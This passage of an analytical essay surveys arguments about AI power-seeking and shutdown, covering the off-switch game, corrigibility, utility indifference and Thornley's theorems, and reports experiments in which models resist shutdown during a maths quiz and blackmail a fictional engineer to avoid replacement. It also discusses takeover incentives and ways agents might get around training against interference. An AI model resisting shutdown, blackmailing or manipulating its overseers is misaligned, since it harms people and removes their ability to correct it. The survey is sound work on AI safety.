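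The paper also acknowledges other limits. Its agents are optimal and can see the whole state of a finite world, whereas real agents are rarely optimal and see only part of theirs. Even in the model, seeking power isn't always optimal. In one small environment, one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and the other to a position with power 2/3, yet with independent random rewards the first move is best only a third of the time. Power is an average over goals, so a position can have high power because it is very good for a few goals, even if most goals are better served by going elsewhere.

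The definition can also give an agent credit for power it couldn't use. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix therefore gives a version that counts only the best policy the agent knows. In its example, an agent that starts out acting at random learns to reach three outcomes, and later all five. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6 through learning alone.

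The largest gap in the argument is between keeping options open and taking things from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They say that no one yet has a formal understanding of when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

### Thorstad's objections

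Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it gives little support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His first objection, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown. The usual argument for catastrophe uses that claim at a later stage, to answer people who say we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to disempower us. The claim doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower us in the first place. Power in Turner's sense is also just being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

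This seems right about catastrophe, but it does less to support premise 3. If a company builds an off switch and its agent tries to keep anyone from using it, the agent is seeking freedom from interference that the company didn't mean it to have, even if its plans are otherwise benign.

The next objection is about whether the threat is *durable*, meaning hard to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can go from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the small case above, if the agent has two ordinary outcomes and a Dreamland of 98 states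 in which it can settle anywhere, the best outcome lies in Dreamland 98% of the time.

Thorstad says defenders of the theorem therefore have to choose. They can accept that most agents would choose to count sheep, in which case engineers have an easy substitute for an off switch. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them alike. He has sympathy for the second answer, but it gives up the argument from counting states. If 98 states of sheep-counting deserve no more weight than one state of being switched off, then we can infer little about which side of a choice an agent will prefer from the number of states on each side.

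His last objection goes further in the same direction, and I think it is the strongest of the three.

The theorem concerns what happens when somebody shuffles an agent's values, but the agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and the seven other states in Turner's example at 2 or less will shut itself down. Only one shuffle in eight leaves the top value on shutdown, but Thorstad argues that this doesn't make the agent lucky to have such safe preferences. He compares it to a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, helping is best in only a quarter of the shuffles, but he is no more likely to hurt her.

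In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith reports a similar point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to doubt that a car from a factory will work. Likewise, arguments about most possible goals stop being relevant once developers can select among goals strongly enough. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether they can.

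Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to include training in the mathematics in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of these. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown. This partly answers Thorstad, because training has already ruled out many of the shuffles. But the agent's behaviour still depends on which compatible goal it learns, and training could favour the harmless ones even if most are dangerous. A later section discusses how training selects goals.

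Russell's coffee argument also supports Goal Pursuit, and it doesn't depend on counting because it considers one goal at a time. It applies to Dreamland as well as shutdown, since a robot can't fetch coffee in either state. Thorstad's objections to shuffling don't affect this argument. But it shows only that the agent has some reason to stay on, in the same weak sense that Thorstad has some reason to rob a bank.

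### What follows from knowing nothing about the goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow argues that we can't predict very much about a rational agent without knowing what it wants. He considers an instrumentally rational agent with randomly selected desires, and finds that it leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He doesn't find that it generally leans towards acquiring resources or power.

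The tendency to prefer actions that leave more choices for later resembles Turner's result, but Gallow doubts that it threatens anyone. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option open need not want to make that option as secure as possible. For example, many people leave a spare key with a neighbour so that they can get in if they lose their own, but hardly any would buy the neighbour's house to protect the key.

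Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. Tarsney takes this warning seriously but thinks the thesis contains some truth, which he tries to state without the formal framework of reinforcement learning. He objects that the earlier theorems, including Krakovna and Kramár's, assume a particular kind of goal (a discounted sum of rewards over time) and particular kinds of situation, so they give limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

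Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each point it can choose from a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It maximises expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are unknown, so he treats them as random, on three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

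An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The table gives the chance that a random agent picks the more powerful of two options, which depends on how "larger" is defined.

| What the more powerful option offers | Chance that a random agent picks it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other option, and more | More than half |
| Improvement on the other option in every direction | Certain |
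| All the lotteries of the other option and more, once outcomes are relabelled | At least half |
| Improvement in every direction, once outcomes are relabelled | More than half |

Improvement in every direction means that the agent can do a bit better than before, whatever it wants. Money and computing power come close to this, although Tarsney admits that treating them this way takes quite a lot of idealisation. Survival fits the first row, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits a weaker version of the same idea, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

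These results are simple, and Gallow might still call them uninteresting. But they imply that if one position is better than another in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

But real options are seldom so neatly ordered. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents prefer. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should eliminate the disaster, because that guarantees a satisfactory result, while the other option gives only a five-in-six chance of one. An agent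 that cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, because it then gets a half instead of a third. Which option brings more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which are assumed to be unknown.

The ranking problem matters less as the available power grows. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent in the model, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope to gain that much power and trying is dangerous.

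One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense, either. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any of them could have got any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. That would probably be true of a company and an AI agent it was trying to switch off. Tarsney doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have random goals, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe.

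### When the attempt is likely to fail

Even if an agent sees some value in power, whether it seeks power depends on its other options. Carlsmith says he left this too vague in some of his earlier work. He now thinks one has to compare the agent's best plan for gaining power with its best plan that doesn't involve gaining power, rather than just point to some incentive to seek it.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* mostly discusses the extreme case, an attempt to take over the world, and lists what must be true for such an attempt to be rational. The agent must be able to plan, and its plans must drive what it does. It must be coherent enough to carry a plan through, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. A takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for the takeover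 to succeed and then be useful. An agent that only wants coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that.

Carlsmith expects useful agents to meet most of these conditions, but he is less sure that they will pursue goals over a long enough period. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, need a longer view, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the unlimited future.

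The incentives come next. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, uses the word *ambition* for how much an agent wants the power it would get, *inhibition* for how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and *failure aversion* for how much it dislikes trying and failing. The agent weighs these, along with its chance of success, against how satisfied it would be with the best harmless alternative. In simplified form, with $p$ as the probability of success, an attempt is rational when

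$$p\,(S - C) + (1-p)\,F > B$$

$S$ is the value the agent places on success, $F$ the value it places on failure, $B$ the value of the harmless alternative, and $C$ the value it loses by taking the distasteful steps. Suppose $S$ is 100, $F$ is 0, $B$ is 90 and $C$ is 0. The agent should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If $F$ is −100, perhaps because the developers would retrain the agent into something it dislikes, the chance must be above 95%. If $C$ is 10 or more, no chance of success is high enough.

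An agent can value power and still not seek it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Controlling the world's resources would let them check again and again that the paperclip existed, but taking over would require a month of hacking and construction away from home. So they stay home, make the paperclip, and accept a little doubt about whether it exists. The way an agent takes power can also reduce what that power is worth. You might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom, but not want the wasteland that would be left if the only way to take it were with nuclear weapons.

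Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid this problem by assuming an agent so capable that it could easily take over in many different ways. Such an agent is almost certain to succeed, so its aversion to failure stops mattering. Its inhibitions matter less too, because an agent that won't lie or kill can look for a way to take over that doesn't involve what it understands as lying or killing. When takeover is this easy, even a slight preference for having the world's resources is enough to motivate it. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI improved very rapidly. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, since somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and people could use them to guard against it. However, those systems might join the takeover instead of preventing it.

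The same inequality is less reassuring about small amounts of power. An agent that uses a password it wasn't given, or runs its job on a spare machine without asking, stands to gain little but also risks little. If success is worth 91, failure 89 and doing without 90, any chance of success above one half makes the attempt worthwhile. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also covers these milder cases, including interference with shutdown and modest grabs for resources. Developers can change the calculation by making such attempts harder or by training agents to dislike them, which Carlsmith compares to how societies prevent crime with both locks and upbringing.

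### Which of the claims survives

Goal Realization still holds. Power helps with a very wide range of goals, even if Tarsney is right that it is sometimes unclear which of two positions has more power.

Goal Pursuit holds in a weaker form than Bostrom gave it. An agent that plans towards an outcome will tend to acquire access, resources or freedom from interference when they help with its task, take little effort to get, and conflict with nothing else it cares about. Whether many agents will meet that last condition depends on how they are trained, so theorems about random goals can't establish it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains unproven, because it requires agents that are very likely to succeed or that care very little about what happens to people, and neither follows from the usefulness of power.

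This poses some difficulty for premise 3 even if developers choose every final goal correctly, because an agent's goal doesn't settle how the agent will pursue it. Defenders of the premise have to argue that developers also give their agents strong enough reasons not to take power they weren't offered, or that developers catch the agents that take it.

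## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

People can presumably switch off a machine that misbehaves. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the idea in a 1951 radio lecture, imagining people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This works only if the machine doesn't interfere. LeCun and others see no reason why it would, since nobody would give a machine a wish to live.

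Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot shows how another goal could give a machine a reason to preserve itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and that it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chance of delivering the coffee. Leaving the switch alone limits that chance to 95%, and disabling the switch removes the limit. A robot that chooses whichever plan is more likely to deliver coffee will therefore disable the switch, even though the calculation assigns no value to the robot's existence.

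In a 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell adds that the robot might even have an incentive to exterminate anyone who could interfere. That incentive depends on coffee being the only thing the robot cares about. To disable the switch, the robot only needs to care more about the coffee than about leaving the switch alone.

### Four sources of self-preservation

The coffee robot protects itself so that it can deliver coffee. Once it has done that and expects no further orders, it has no reason to guard its off switch. A system could also have its own survival as a final goal, in which case it would keep guarding the switch after its work was finished.

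Self-preservation might also come from imitating human writing, a possibility Bengio raised. A language model facing shutdown might plead, bargain or fight, as characters threatened with death usually do in stories, without working out whether survival would help it achieve anything. This can be hard to distinguish from means-end reasoning. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that language models sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown and give the reason that it would stop them achieving their goals. The models may be reasoning as Russell's robot does, or they may just be repeating an argument that people have published many times.

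Finally, selection could favour systems that persist, even if no system has a reason to. For example, a few of a thousand slightly different AI assistants might happen to make their users feel guilty about cancelling. If users drop the others more often and companies copy the ones that last, most assistants will eventually be hard to get rid of. LeCun and Zador are right that AI systems never went through natural selection, but a market could have a similar, weaker effect.

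The remedies differ too. A safer goal might remove a system's instrumental reason to resist shutdown without changing a habit it picked up from novels. The arguments below are about self-preservation as a means to a goal, the only one of the four that follows from having a task.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell and three colleagues (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), examines when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

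Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

A robot that wants to avoid mistakes will keep its off switch working, because a human pressing it would be evidence that the robot's planned action was a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether to switch it off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

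Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) + 0.4 \times (-10)e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when $e$ is below 0.4. At $e = 0.5$, the human's decision to use the switch is random and gives the robot no information, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the possible gain and loss are equal in size, any robot that thinks its action is more likely good than bad will defer only when the human errs less often than it would by acting. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore bypass a human who errs 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a human who never errs, and loses $10e$ by waiting for a fallible one.

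People would sometimes want a machine to keep someone from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the car needs to be right about where it is going. People most need to be able to switch off a robot when it is certain but mistaken, and its certainty gives it little reason to let them.

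Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what its owner wants is less useful to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the problem as finding a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness.

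The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The robot must also be uncertain about what she wants, not just about how to achieve a fixed goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already described an agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and study the question carefully, yet still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

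### Why a shutdown button is hard to design

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds new systems. They study the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button and do its normal work otherwise. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it, and any agent it creates should obey the button too.

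An obvious design gives the agent one goal for normal work and a second goal, shutting down, that takes over when somebody presses a button. It is hard to decide how much utility the second goal should provide. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from working normally. If shutting down on command provides 2, the agent will give up almost 8 to stop someone who was certain to press the button. If shutting down provides 20, the agent will want somebody to press the button, and if it can't reach the button itself, it may do something alarming so that its programmers press it.

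Setting the two values equal removes both incentives, but only while they stay equal. An agent that won the lottery would suddenly have more to gain by staying on. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had therefore proposed a correction that changes with the agent's situation. With $U_N$ as the value of normal work and $U_S$ as the value of shutting down properly, the agent maximises

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

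where $f$ is the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the value it would expect from shutting down. This pays the agent for everything it loses through shutdown, so it won't spend anything to change the chance of a press. The method is called *utility indifference*.

Soares and colleagues show that the correction fails in two ways. First, the agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down properly. Suppose it is writing software for machinery on a building site. It won't go to even the slightest trouble to make the machines stop on command, because the correction would compensate it for the damage if they didn't.

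The agent also behaves as though the button will stay unpressed, and this distorts its choices. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it just watches the coin, it values its position at 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent would value its position at 10. It will therefore build the arm, even though doing so has no effect on the coin.

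Soares and colleagues also argue against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because an agent with a reason to get around its programmers would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

### Thornley's theorems

These results concern agents that maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The setting is a moment at which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. At first he assumes that interfering is free and affects only the chance of a press. The other assumptions are about the agent:

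- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It cares about what happens as a result of its trying to interfere with the button, but not about the attempt itself.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between lotteries that it likes equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
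- It prefers a higher chance of getting the better of two lotteries.

Such an agent will reliably get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, whichever it prefers. The button is safe only if the agent has no preference about whether it is pressed.

Thornley's next theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference. It keeps the assumptions about other options and about A, B and C, and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. His example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either, and among lives of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life, because four is better than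 three. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, so at most six can be ties, and the agent has a preference about the other 30 or more.

The remaining theorem drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. It also assumes completeness, and that the agent cares only about how well it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown comes. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, and that a day with no facts before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow morning if staying on would let it find 101 facts tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. Developers could make the agent less patient, but an agent that can't wait for results is less useful.

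The easiest assumption to break seems to be that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes with the button, since developers could train it to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that they could be sure the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking the way to the button might learn to dislike blocking the way, but not to dislike building a decoy button, talking people out of pressing the real one, or making copies of itself that ignore the button. Its dislike might also be strong enough to stop it in every training situation, but not in one where it had far more to gain.

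### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness, so that the agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If someone were exactly indifferent between a career in law and one in music, an extra dollar from the law firm would make them choose law, but someone who can't choose between the two will probably still be unable to after the dollar is added. Likewise, a fact-finder with no preference between long and short lives could prefer five facts to four whenever the lengths were equal, without preferring a long life with five facts to a short one with four. It would therefore have a reason to work well but no reason to interfere with the button.

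Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave in roughly this way, as Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and they can make a game longer by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The researchers score each agent on *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent makes every available game length equally likely, and *usefulness*, the coins it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

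Thorstad objects that an owner wouldn't pay for this kind of usefulness. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, a fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, but an ordinary agent would choose the long game every time and collect 100. The loss has no upper limit, because adding coins to the long game doesn't change how often a neutral agent chooses it. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

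How bad this is depends on who is supposed to decide when an agent stops. A company that wants a longer run can leave its agent on, so the agent doesn't need to arrange that itself. It is a problem if staying on requires the agent to take initiative, since it has no reason to. The experiments also used small grids, where an agent can't hide anything or talk anyone out of pressing a button.

### Agents that want to be shut down

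In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the reverse of the coffee robot, an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. If it could reach its off switch, it would press the switch and do nothing else. To get work out of it, its owners would block its access to the switch until it had completed enough tasks.

For example, owners who worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that couldn't hack would have to earn access by working. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut down instead of attacking anyone. The goal of being shut down would therefore act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. It also has a natural end point, because an agent that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, whereas an agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them in case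 it has miscounted.

The main objection to building an agent that wants to be shut down comes from Soares and colleagues. Such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, and being dangerous or unbearable might be the quickest way. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a relatively safe failure, since the owners could shut down the agent and design better barriers for the next version. They also suggest punishing bad behaviour with a *slow shutdown*, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but stops just short of shutting it down. This may work for an agent that makes disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals. It is less convincing for one whose first successful threat does serious harm, and owners would have to recognise the manipulation to respond correctly.

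Another objection, made in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), is that an agent that seeks its own shutdown will shut down instead of performing useful tasks. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) therefore discusses giving the agent a second goal to pursue if it fails to shut down, so that shutdown works only as a failsafe in case the agent is more powerful than its makers expected. But an agent might create other powerful AI systems before shutting down, to make sure that its shutdown succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson also mention that an agent that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world so that none of them was left running.

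### Where the argument for self-preservation fails

Russell's reasoning applies only to agents that can affect whether they stay on and expect to gain something by staying on, which excludes many systems. Carlsmith's point about short time horizons also applies to off switches. If fetching coffee takes two minutes and disabling the switch takes ten, the robot should fetch the coffee. Disabling the switch can become worthwhile if an owner combines hundreds of short tasks into one long job.

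The argument also fails for systems that don't plan beyond the current answer. A chatbot that translates a paragraph and stops has no later step for shutdown to interrupt. MuZero plans its moves very well, but Thornley points out that it doesn't represent the possibility that people could switch it off, and couldn't stop them if it did. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. Imitation could still lead a language model with no plan to write a moving plea for its life.

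The most important exceptions are agents whose goals include accepting shutdown, much as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it there, but prefers to drop it if Thorstad asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence, as in the off-switch game. If people urgently want an agent to stop, it should take more seriously the possibility that it is about to do something terrible.

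An agent like this breaks Thornley's assumption that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, because it also cares about ignoring a request in itself. Thornley doubted whether training can make such an attitude general and strong enough. Thorstad is more optimistic because current models learn general features of situations. He says that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he is mainly arguing against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He doesn't claim that they will always do what people want, and an agent could accept an urgent, well-explained order to stop but still get around a routine one that interrupted its work.

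## Experiments on whether models resist being shut down

The arguments about coffee robots and shutdown buttons concern what an agent would have reason to do. Since 2025, researchers have also threatened language models with shutdown or replacement and recorded what happens. Some of the models resist, but it is much less clear why. The cause matters for premise 3 because a developer can fix a badly worded prompt more easily than an attachment to survival.

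### A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

The best-known study is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would run a script to deactivate it. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

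The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3's rate fell to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate was 67% when they specified that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when they put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

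Thorstad finds the first figures unsurprising, since the user had asked for a finished quiz and nothing suggested that shutdown was more than an interruption. He adds that the task was harmless and that this is one study of one task. After the instruction was added, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread resistance.

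An instruction to allow shutdown can help only if users remember to give it, and many won't. Without it, GPT-5 and o3 resisted shutdown in most runs. OpenAI presumably didn't mean its models to work around an off switch to finish a quiz. The models were pursuing the goal the user gave them, but by a means that nobody had chosen.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, built a similar test to find out why models behave this way. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the test 1,000 times. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as complying only if it responded to the warning by immediately requesting the next problem, which let the shutdown happen. Submitting its answers early counted as a failure.

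| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown warning during the quiz, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The same warning, after an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same warning, after an instruction that shutdown overrides everything else and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As in the row above, plus the news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
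| A shutdown order after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. Gemini did not resist most when a newer model was about to replace it for good, and it did not go on resisting after the quiz was over. We would expect it to do both if it valued its own survival. When it failed to comply during the quiz, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress.

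In its reasoning, the model also suggested that the warning might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% in the second. The DeepMind researchers compare the model to someone in an escape room who reaches for a key and is told that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume they were supposed to find a way around the rule.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the result is better evidence of a risk of accidents than of models with their own agenda. They don't claim their wording would work in other settings, and they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could still matter for a model that millions of people use.

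Palisade accepts much of this. A member of its team replied that the resistance seems to come from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed it came from a wish to survive. But similar wording had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The team member also said that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard each side looked, and Palisade had found the resistance on roughly its second try.

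People still disagree about how reassuring this should be. If a model takes its goals from its prompt, a company can write into the system prompt that shutdown always comes first, and expect the model to obey. People who worry about instrumental convergence answer that each new task can still give the model a reason to stay on. A rule about shutdown also doesn't cover other actions that would help the model finish a task but that nobody wants it to take. I think the DeepMind researchers are right about this test, but their fix depends on someone foreseeing the conflict and writing the right instruction for it.

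### Blackmail at a fictional company

Resisting shutdown in the maths quiz harms nobody, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models would hurt someone to avoid being replaced. Its 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on self-preservation, which covers attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere and what the card calls opportunistic blackmail. In the blackmail test, Opus 4 played an office assistant that learned from emails that another system would soon replace it. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer responsible for the replacement in 84% of runs. In a passage quoted by Quartz, Anthropic says that all the versions it tested "can be made to act inappropriately in service of goals related to self-preservation".

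The qualification "can be made to" matters because the testers designed the situation to tempt the model. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested models from several companies in the same kind of scenario. In the version Thorstad recounts, Claude reads fictional emails showing that a supervisor plans to shut it down at five o'clock and is having an affair. Claude threatens to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancels the shutdown.

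Some versions also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Lynch and colleagues then removed this conflict by giving the model no explicit goal and including an email that said its replacement had the same operational priorities and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. In their written reasoning, some doubted the email or took the affair as a sign that the executive couldn't be trusted. Others simply cited the importance of self-preservation, or ethical rules that nobody had given them. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup. Explicit instructions not to cause harm didn't reliably prevent it.

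An unfinished task is a weaker explanation here than in the quiz, because the replacement would have carried on the same work. But the scenario is structured like a thriller, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the plot. The model discovers a secret, a deadline approaches, and the person with the secret is about to shut the model down. Quartz compares Opus 4 to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew when they plan to disconnect it.

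Later attempts to repeat these results have produced very different rates of harmful behavior. *TrustMI* (2026) reran a blackmail scenario and a leaking scenario on six models with publicly available weights. In one of the scenarios, when the models were given an explicit goal and threatened with replacement, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B acted harmfully in 76% of runs and the other five models in none. The published margins of error suggest a small sample of about 25 runs per model, so a model that scored zero could have a true rate as high as 13%.

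*TrustMI* also altered the models' internal activity to change how much they trusted their users. Qwen's rate of harmful actions ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the setting. Interventions this strong may disrupt a model in other ways, but the range suggests that the 76% doesn't measure a fixed attachment to survival.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried two of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, with only three runs in each condition. Every model refused to take part in corporate espionage. In the blackmail scenario, models refused or hedged, and many of the hedged answers were cut off for length partway through what looked like a refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* recommends harder and less public scenarios for a real test. By 2026 the blackmail scenario was famous, so a model could have learned both the plot and the desired response during training.

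### The same decision from both sides

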